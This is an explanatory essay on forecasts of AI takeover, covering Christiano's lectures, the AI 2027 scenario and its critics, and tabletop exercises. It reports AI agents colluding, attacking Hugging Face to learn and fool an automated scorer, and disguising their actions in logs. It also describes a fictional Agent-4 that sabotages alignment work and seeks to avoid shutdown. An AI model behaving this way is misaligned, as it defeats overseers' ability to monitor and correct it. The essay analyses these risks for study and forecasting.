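In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, on why AI might try to take over, why it might succeed, and what to do about it. He argued for a path to takeover without telling a story. Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. In an earlier talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) had warned the audience that it would be "a little bit on the crazier end".

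The argument starts with training, where developers reward AI models for high scores and the models increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Meanwhile, AI is starting to automate AI research. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He expected machine learning research to speed up as mathematics had, despite being messier and needing more computing power. He also thought such systems would be hard to shut down, because anyone who gave them up would fall behind rivals who hadn't, and the systems could disrupt attempts to agree on a shutdown.

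Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years, and roughly even odds if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He said there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events from which to calculate such numbers, so they express a personal judgement. Some of his numbers can still be scored. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him giving about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. People will be able to check that forecast by the end of 2027, which they can't do with any of the takeover stories.

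He could also point to a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators working with the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few separate escapes. Instead, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from each other had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents accepted failure on their own task to help the group, and some disguised their actions in the records.

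Mowshowitz wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) that LessWrong readers would have dismissed a story with the same events as "too on the nose". The incident includes real examples of things that Gwern, Yudkowsky and Soares had to invent, including AIs that cooperate in secret and break out in pursuit of a score. It also differs from their plots. Clippy begins as one system that wants its own reward, while OpenAI's agents started separately, recruited each other and sometimes gave up their own reward for the group. Someone who had prepared only for a single scheming AI would not have been looking for this kind of cooperation.

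A summary published with Christiano's lectures says that the incident followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt, but that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those two missing elements are the main differences between a takeover and very elaborate cheating. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their task. Mowshowitz finds Christiano's path plausible but says it could end early if an AI got its reward and lost interest, if it decided that going further was too risky, or if people noticed in time. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano describes the harms so far as "very small-scale".

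The evidence also has gaps. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them. Agents also took over some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the part of the incident that most resembles a takeover. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that the investigators didn't evaluate this because it happened outside the period their data covered.

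Cotra felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. That figure is hard to test because nobody has a scale for the distance. In late August she made a more specific claim that is easier to check. She wrote that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. She thought it plausible that such an operation could then grow into a takeover, but didn't say it was likely.

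## AI 2027: a dated scenario offered as a forecast

Most takeover stories avoid dates, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives a month for almost every step of a takeoff, along with figures for computing power, company revenue and the speed of research. It presents the scenario as a best guess and gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal. It was published in April 2025, so people could check a good part of it by December 2026.

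### The 2021 predecessor

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, posted an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", on LessWrong in August 2021. It tells a year-by-year story starting in 2022. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but, as he admits in the announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

*AI 2027* credits Kokotajlo's post with four correct predictions, all made more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers; inference scaling, or spending more computing power on each answer; sweeping controls on chip exports; and training runs costing $100 million. *AI 2027* also concedes that he got many things wrong. For example, he expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta had a strong AI player by late 2022. He also expected AI-driven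 propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into ideological territories. This has happened much less than he expected, and the newsletter Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* co-author as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 post could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years. Alexander worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Selection is also a problem, because many people were guessing about AI in 2021 and this post became famous because it did well. The post is decent evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading, but weaker evidence about his judgement of takeoff, since it ended before one began.

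### How the authors built it

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to write the sequel. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and repeated the process. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

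The story drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In *About Us*, the AI Futures Project thanks reviewers with differing views, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the well-known sceptic Gary Marcus. Marcus later dismissed the scenario as fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

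AI 2027 bases its forecasts through the end of 2026 mostly on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and test scores. For 2027, it relies on two further models.

The timelines model estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. It starts from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the coding tasks an AI can handle by how long a skilled person would need to do them. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person several years. The model then adds time for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real work.

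The takeoff model covers progress after the superhuman coder. For each later milestone, it estimates how long humans alone would need to get there from the previous one, then shortens that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. If humans would need four years and AI makes research ten times faster on average, the step takes about five months.

### The takeoff, month by month

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The scenario's AI R&D multiplier applies only to improvements in algorithms, which AI 2027 counts as about half of AI progress. It leaves out growth in computing power, which supplies the other half. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall progress is therefore only about five times faster.

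| Date in the story | Stage | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI can do all the thinking involved in AI research | 25 |
| September 2027 | Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

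In the ending where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder.

Agent-3 depends on two breakthroughs. The first lets the model reason without words. A model that reasons in text passes itself one token at a time, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). Passing its internal numbers back instead could carry over a thousand times more information, but people can't read them. The second is a training loop. OpenBrain lets the model reason for a long time, or runs many copies, to get better answers than it would normally give. It then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. This already worked for maths and code, where a computer can check the answer. In the story, it starts working for research too, because the models have become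 good enough at judging less clear-cut work.

OpenBrain's workforce grows much faster than its output. In March it has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast because coding is only part of the work and experiments still need chips. By September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, and it is still short of computing power.

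Meanwhile, China steals Agent-2 in February. Its leading company, DeepCent, is about two months behind by autumn, which makes any American pause look expensive.

Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain can train it to be honest only where someone can check the answer. It develops the goals of continuing its research and avoiding shutdown, and it plans to build a successor that is loyal to itself. The safety team finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception, though none of this is proof.

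In October 2027 someone leaks the team's memo to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it, Agent-4 designs its successor, and humanity is dead by the middle of 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shelves Agent-4 and builds more transparent systems, and people stay in control. The authors wrote the race ending first because they considered it more plausible. They prefer the choice to slow down, but they don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan.

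The decision is hard because nobody can read Agent-4's thoughts. When they wrote AI 2027, the authors knew of no leading company that used wordless reasoning in its best models, but they guessed it would become worthwhile by April 2027. AI 2027 says misalignment would be much easier to notice if the systems that first automate research still reason in mostly honest English, and that the story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

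### The timelines model and its critics

The best-known attack came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal criticized a version of the trend in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together take 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in a little over four years, whether today's AI can handle tasks of an hour or a second. Because the forecast hardly depends on how good AI is now, it makes little use of the data. Titotal also complained that a graph published with the scenario didn't match the model.

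AI 2027 offers an argument for a curve of this kind. Skilled people can carry on with a project for as long as it takes, so an AI that fully matched them would have no limit on its time horizon, and steady doubling would never produce an unlimited horizon. This supports an upward bend at some point, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts or how sharp it is.

They accepted some of the criticism. In July 2025 they published changes that made the model's median date a year and a half later, and in December they corrected the graph. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was saying that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon would mean coding is fully automated, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree strongly about the bend.

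The project added a simpler method based on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the company's engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of roughly May 2028. The method's weak point is its starting data, which come partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff about how much faster AI makes them. In METR's controlled trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it.

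The forecasting company FutureSearch co-wrote the timelines forecast, but its forecasters had expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected (FutureSearch, 2025).

### 2027 as the most likely year

The title led many readers to think the authors were confident about 2027. They have since added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode can be earlier than the median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year a bit less, 2027 is the mode even though most of the probability falls after it.

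Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 at publication. Alexander, writing at Astral Codex Ten, suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he had added time for unknown mistakes in the model. The distinction between the scenario's dates and its authors' forecasts was there from the start, but the website's name, AI 2027, made it hard to remember. In January 2026 the authors published a list of press misreadings, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, and wrote that they "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year".

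Their estimates then moved in both directions. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in late 2029 and Lifland in early 2032. The press reported that they had pushed their forecasts back, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote that his median was now earlier, at mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Their estimates changed little in August. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that the two men's forecasts hadn't moved closer together, and got the reply that this was "increasingly causing me angst".

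The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in response to new measurements from Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

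It is too early to call this a vindication, since 2027 hasn't happened. Forecasters should revise their forecasts on new evidence, but these dates moved by several years within one year, which shows how much they depend on a few recent data points. The milestones also changed, from a superhuman coder to an "automated coder" and then a superhuman researcher, so the dates on a chart aren't always for the same milestone.

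### How the project graded itself

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as it had predicted. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power, and the group trusted that average less.

The predictions varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation around four months later than predicted. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the timelines model, or 0.66 times the pace shown in the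 mistaken graph.

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey on similar questions. Its respondents also overestimated AI performance on the bug-fixing test, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

AI 2027 did badly on uplift, meaning how much AI helps researchers, because it overestimated uplift at the start of the scenario. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project thought actual uplift had only reached that starting estimate. It argued in comments that the grade might therefore be too harsh. That may be true for the rate of change, but the starting estimate was still wrong.

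The August regrading raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It dropped some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores on which the scenario had done poorly, so the two grades aren't directly comparable. It also recorded a clear miss on China. AI 2027 has Beijing begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and pool its chips at one giant site, but the regrading found no sign of this. OpenBrain's lead didn't materialise either, since the top American companies were within about two months of each other. The biggest quantitative error was over how much the public cares about AI, although that has little to do with how fast the technology improves.

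*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside tally on LessWrong, rated 53 predictions in April 2026: 27 were confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 were behind, and 22 were "emerging" or not yet testable. The scenario's record looks very good or middling depending on how generously one treats "emerging".

Some matches also depend on interpretation. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines people sympathetic to AI safety in May 2027 because of the government's security demands. FutureSearch compares this with events in 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models of Anthropic, a company founded around safety, and a judge blocked a related measure. The political logic is similar, but a strict scorer would mark the prediction wrong because the event was different and came a year early.

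AI 2027's predictions were most accurate about technology and business and least accurate about governments. Many of its early predictions were easy because they covered events only months away, and its authors admit that one passage was already true when they published it.

### What METR measured in 2026

The central claim of AI 2027 is that AI will speed up AI research. In the scenario, research moves 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as it would without AI's help and, according to the project's later account, 1.9 times as fast at the end of that year.

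The most detailed real evidence comes from Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, then published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of test results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

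METR thought the true overall figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. Staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

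Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, saying that publishing it "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He may well be right, but without that evidence outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimate into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, roughly by taking 80% of the extra 0.9, which is 0.72. They concluded that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this much acceleration by November was less than 4%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3.

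The five-month lead depends on how one converts between the two measures. METR's figure covers all progress, while the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. If algorithms make up half of progress, as the story assumes, an overall speed-up of 1.7 needs a multiplier of 2.4, because the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7. OpenBrain passes 2.4 around January 2027, which would make the lead closer to two months. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, AI's share would be about 1.24 and reality would be behind the story.

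The date of the next milestone, a superhuman researcher, is just as sensitive to how the trend is extended. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods and got medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. They hadn't worked out why their model had been wrong.

METR's report covers only Anthropic, and the evidence here on OpenAI consists of company statements rather than measurements. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That is seven months after *AI 2027* has AI do all the thinking involved in AI research, though the two milestones may not match exactly. In October 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, described March 2028 as an internal goal and said the company might completely fail to meet it, according to HotNews.ro.

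In *AI 2027*, one company pulls ahead because it is the best at using AI to speed up its AI research. In 2026, the clearest sign of AI speeding up AI research came from one company's index of easily checked tasks.

### The objection about pace

Some critics think the world will change more slowly than the scenario predicts. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert who helped write the International AI Safety Report, expects the enormous inertia of the real world to delay any complete change in society, HotNews.ro reports. He also thinks AI would need many more practical skills before a scenario like *AI 2027* could come true.

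Part of this objection does not apply to *AI 2027*, because most of its takeoff happens inside one company. OpenBrain needs only chips and its own researchers to get from Agent-2 to Agent-4, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms doesn't stop it. Slow adoption matters much more for what comes later, such as changes to jobs, factories and armies.

Murray's point about practical skills is more central to the scenario. Much real work, including research, is open-ended, with no answer that a computer can check. OpenBrain's loop works only because its models learn to judge such work well enough to train on it. Otherwise, OpenBrain would have excellent AI coders but still need people to decide which experiments are worth running. METR's figures can't show whether real models can learn this judgement, because they come from tasks a computer can check. An early result the AI Futures Project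 mentions, in which one of Anthropic's models matched human experts at research judgement, has the same limitation. A better test would be whether companies start letting AI choose their research directions, and whether progress holds up when they do.

### One story or five

Other scenario writers describe several possible futures instead of one. *Advanced AI: Possible futures*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has five scenarios: a takeoff, a plateau in AI progress, an arms race, the dominance of a few large companies, and international diplomacy. A reader who sees all five is unlikely to think that the centre expects any particular one, and an official can check whether a policy would still make sense if AI stalled.

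*AI 2027* tells one story that splits into two endings. Both assume that AI automates research in 2027, that China steals a model and that the leading system turns against its makers. Neither ending is much use to someone who doubts that automating research would lead to an intelligence explosion. Its authors explored other branches and offered to pay for more, but far fewer people have probably read those.

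A single story makes it easier to tell whether its authors were wrong. If a set of five futures includes both a takeoff and a plateau, almost any outcome will resemble one of them, so the set is very hard to refute unless its authors attach probabilities. The AI Futures Project could work out that events were running at 65% of the predicted pace only because it had committed to one schedule. Writing a single story also forced the authors to decide how many Agent-3 copies OpenBrain could run and how much they would speed up its research. A vaguer account could have omitted both figures, leaving critics much less to argue with.

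Kokotajlo and Lifland seem to need both the single story, which they use to measure how fast AI is progressing, and probability distributions, which they use to say what they expect. The distributions are much less vivid than the story's Agent-4, and the press mostly reported the year in the title.

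## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise and AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo's team ran tabletop exercises while writing AI 2027, and the AI Futures Project offers to run them for other groups. In July 2026 the project published a second long scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, which sets out what governments should do about a takeoff. Participants make the decisions in the exercises, whereas the project made all of them in Plan A.

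### How a session runs

The AI Futures Project says a session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. One person plays the US president, and others play the heads of AI companies, the Chinese leadership or America's allies. One player represents the whole AI safety community, and at least one plays the AI. The game starts at the April 2027 point in the AI 2027 story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project chose this moment because it is the last one in the story that its writers consider anything like a robust prediction. They expect governments to do little before then and to consider extreme moves afterwards.

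The AI player first rolls dice to determine the AI's goals, which may match human values, conflict with them, or be a mixture. Each round then lasts about half an hour and represents a few months. The players negotiate and choose their actions, and a facilitator from the project decides what those actions cause. The AI grows more capable at the pace set in AI 2027.

Four hours is enough time for at most eight rounds. If the group plays all eight and a dozen players each make one serious move per round, the facilitator has at most two and a half minutes to rule on each move, even if the whole round is spent on rulings.

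The project had run the exercise more than 30 times when it wrote this description. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most sessions end with superintelligence, in large part because the AI keeps improving unless the players stop it, and they have only a few rounds to do so. Cyberattacks happen in every session, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a third world war in a few.

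### Humans playing a superintelligence

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in a session he described in 2025. The dice rolls were unfavorable to the humans. His AI wasn't evil, but he had to put its survival ahead of doing right by humanity if the two conflicted.

Adler saw immediately that his role would be difficult because he is "not actually a superintelligence", and he assumed that a real one would have better plans than any of his. The problem gets worse each round, because the schedule makes the character smarter while the player stays the same. Adler also had only half an hour to decide what his character would do, whereas a novelist can spend a month on a clever character's decision.

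He got a sense of what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. That seems useful, since people who work on safeguards usually think about how to stop such an AI. But his experience isn't evidence of how likely real AI is to be misaligned, because a dice roll had determined that his AI was misaligned before he made any choices.

A human playing the AI will probably miss some winning plans, which makes the AI too weak. But the group can also make it too strong by assuming it would find a way to win. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a session in Washington where this may have happened. The AI openly went rogue, and the players took a few months to unplug the servers worldwide. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone through manipulation,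 hacking or some method they would never think of, so they counted the game as a loss.

The players never acted out that last part. They chose the shutdown, and the months it took are a reasonable warning that governments might move slowly. But the defeat came from what the people in the room already believed about superintelligence. A group that doubted whether an AI could rebuild from a few computers might have judged the same game a win. The post adds that the shutdown had also removed every AI that might have fought the rogue one.

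Readers of these accounts have suggested having AI systems, or an online crowd working together, play the AI. Either would probably come up with more moves than one person could in half an hour. But neither is a superintelligence, and someone would still have to decide whether the moves worked.

### What the players decide

Zvi Mowshowitz played an earlier version at a conference in November 2024, with the takeoff set in 2026, and wrote about it in *AI 92 behind the curve*. He played OpenAI's Sam Altman until a die roll made him lose a power struggle over a merged national AI project, and then had to play Elon Musk. The game ended well, but only because the AI's values, set by dice rolls, were almost ideal. Mowshowitz thought a misaligned AI would have won one way or another.

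So we can learn very little from the good ending. The events leading up to it are more informative because the players produced them themselves. They kept handing decisions to AIs that seemed helpful and aligned, so the AIs didn't need to manipulate anyone. Anyone who held back expected to lose to someone who hadn't. When Mowshowitz's company tried to take its safety worries to the president, the player in that role was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. Even this behavior depends on the schedule, since a player who holds back for three months falls much less far behind if AI is improving slowly.

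The clearest comparison comes from a participant who played two variants of the exercise. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, everyone else behaved roughly as people expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

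The participant attributed this to bargaining power. If the United States refuses a deal, it probably wins the race and accepts some risk of an AI takeover, so China will gladly take almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China can't make the same threat because it has less computing power. In the exercise, it had nothing to offer an American leadership that didn't care about takeover, and it couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal.

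The organisers set in advance many of the conditions that made the United States seem like the only country able to stop a takeoff. They decided which government was worried and who held the chips, and they started the game about nine months before superintelligence. The players decided how boldly China acted and whether Brazil took the risk of siding with it. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed for a deal earlier and harder, and said he would like to try again.

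There was also only one game of each variant, with the AI's goals drawn at random. Even if the change of roles made no difference and every game had an even chance of ending well, a human win followed by an AI win would happen a quarter of the time. The argument about bargaining power is better evidence than the two results, and people can examine it without playing.

The AIs in "Optimal China" won largely by persuasion. Everyone with power had an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited every quarrel between humans. The American companies' safety tests missed the danger because they checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs will be so persuasive. Mowshowitz had also noticed that a lot depended on when superhuman persuasion arrives, and he reported meeting people who think humans are already close to the limit of what persuasion can do. If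 they are right, real AIs would lack much of what let the AIs in the exercise win.

Some findings don't depend on the dice or the schedule. In the same game, missiles destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips, which made Taiwan's factories more important. If Taiwan adds 3% to the world's stock every month and an attack destroys three-quarters of that stock, the next month's output adds 12% to what remains. Few people would think of this in advance, but anyone can check it once it has come up in a game.

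### The facilitator's quick rulings

Another player complained about the rulings in a comment on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's post about The Endgame, a different AI exercise with about 40 players. The commenter had played both games and wanted to trust them to respond accurately to creative strategies, but the results seemed to depend on how much time the facilitator had for "quick ad-hoc calls". The commenter also felt they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of The Endgame as from more than six hours of the AI Futures exercise.

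Unusual moves probably suffer most from this, because the facilitator is least likely to have thought about them beforehand, and they are also the most likely to teach the project something new. A facilitator who has to improvise will tend to follow the project's existing picture of takeoff, so the session can seem to be independent confirmation of that picture.

The designer of the post wanted players of The Endgame to have limited stocks of chips, talent and money, so that they couldn't simply declare that they had built a factory. These limits would also leave the facilitator less to invent. Another commenter asked Kokotajlo to publish the AI Futures rules, which would at least let outsiders see what is fixed and what someone decides during the game.

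The project's members have sometimes treated the games as evidence. When a critic of AI 2027 suggested strategies that a faction might use in the scenario's closing stages, one member replied that none of them had come up in the wargames. The member called the strategies plausible, though, and conceded that the players might have lacked imagination. That caution seems right, because a game can show that somebody would try a move but is weak evidence that nobody would.

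### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* turns the AI Futures Project's own practice of writing scenarios into a standard for other people's proposals. It argues that anyone who recommends an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. The project claims that many proposals fail this test. Scenario planning, as Wack practiced it at Shell, explores a range of futures, while scenario scrutiny tests a single plan.

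The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their interests given what the others are doing. For example, one proposal is that America should beat China to AGI. If it does, and China responds with a crash programme that will catch up in a year, the writer has to say what America does with that year, because "win the race" leaves that open. America could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China the technology or just enjoy the economic growth, and each choice leads to a very different story.

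The best evidence for the method is that it exposed a mistake in the project's own work. While drafting Plan A, the team wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder. Then they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their real-world policy priorities too.

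A policy's failure in a scenario is harder to interpret. The project argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm does nothing about the central crisis of AI 2027, where OpenBrain must either trust Agent-4 or lose its lead. But it grants that someone who worries mainly about people misusing AI could reject that story and write another in which liability helps. So the test only counts against a policy if its supporters accept the scenario, and much of the argument becomes about which scenario is likely.

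Passing is also easier than it sounds. The project compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which the client should require but which isn't enough to win the contract. But no one can check a story about Chinese politics the way engineers can calculate whether a building will stand. The project admits that writing a scenario can make the writer overconfident, and cites the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge events as more likely when they are easy to imagine.

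It presents the tabletop exercise as a partial remedy. Each player follows the incentives of one role, so the resulting story should be roughly in equilibrium. A reader objected that the equilibrium test fails with leaders like President Trump, whose tariffs and export policies seem to the reader to follow ego or whim more than anyone's interests. The project allows for irrational actors if the writer explains why they behave that way. A player willing to be erratic might handle such a leader better than a writer looking for equilibrium.

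### Plan A's steps and dates

In announcing *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project called Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan starts in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, except that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. The main dates come from Kokotajlo's interview with Lawfare and an outline by the Japanese technology site ITmedia.

| Date in the plan | What happens |
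|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Congress passes modest reforms, and AI dominates the presidential election |
| 2029 | The US and China stop developing new models but keep using existing ones |
| 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that supervises AI development |
| 2030–35 | AI advances under a cap set at the level of top human experts |
| 2035–39 | The cap stays in place while researchers learn to make AI reliably honest and safe |
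| From 2040 | The limits loosen, and AI advances to superintelligence |

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both are trying to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries first take joint control of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They then track down existing chips through sales records and the huge power demands of data centres, and move them to sites that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

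That calculation is one reason the plan doesn't go more slowly. The others are that arms control treaties tend to collapse and that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware small enough to hide. The plan therefore uses the extra time for alignment work. Very large numbers of AIs at the level of top human experts do this work inside guarded data centres, where the connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and people can still read their reasoning.

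In Plan A, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of roughly 70% a year. By 2035 AI does about 85% of all work, according to ITmedia, and Americans live partly on a dividend paid from its earnings. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices. The dividend grows 64-fold in those two years, far faster than the economy, because the plan ties it to computing power.

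The scenario depends on an American government that makes only good choices. Alexander says so openly, and adds that every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". He already regretted that almost nothing important happens in it before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to get first and would make the deal more likely.

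### How people responded

The most common objection was political. Reed Albergotti wrote in Semafor that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside self-interest. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis and that people with more political skill might turn it into something persuasive. He also told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it's still good to recommend what would work, even to an audience that probably won't listen. This is a fair defence of publishing an unlikely plan, but it is less helpful to an official who wants to know what to do if only half of the plan is achievable.

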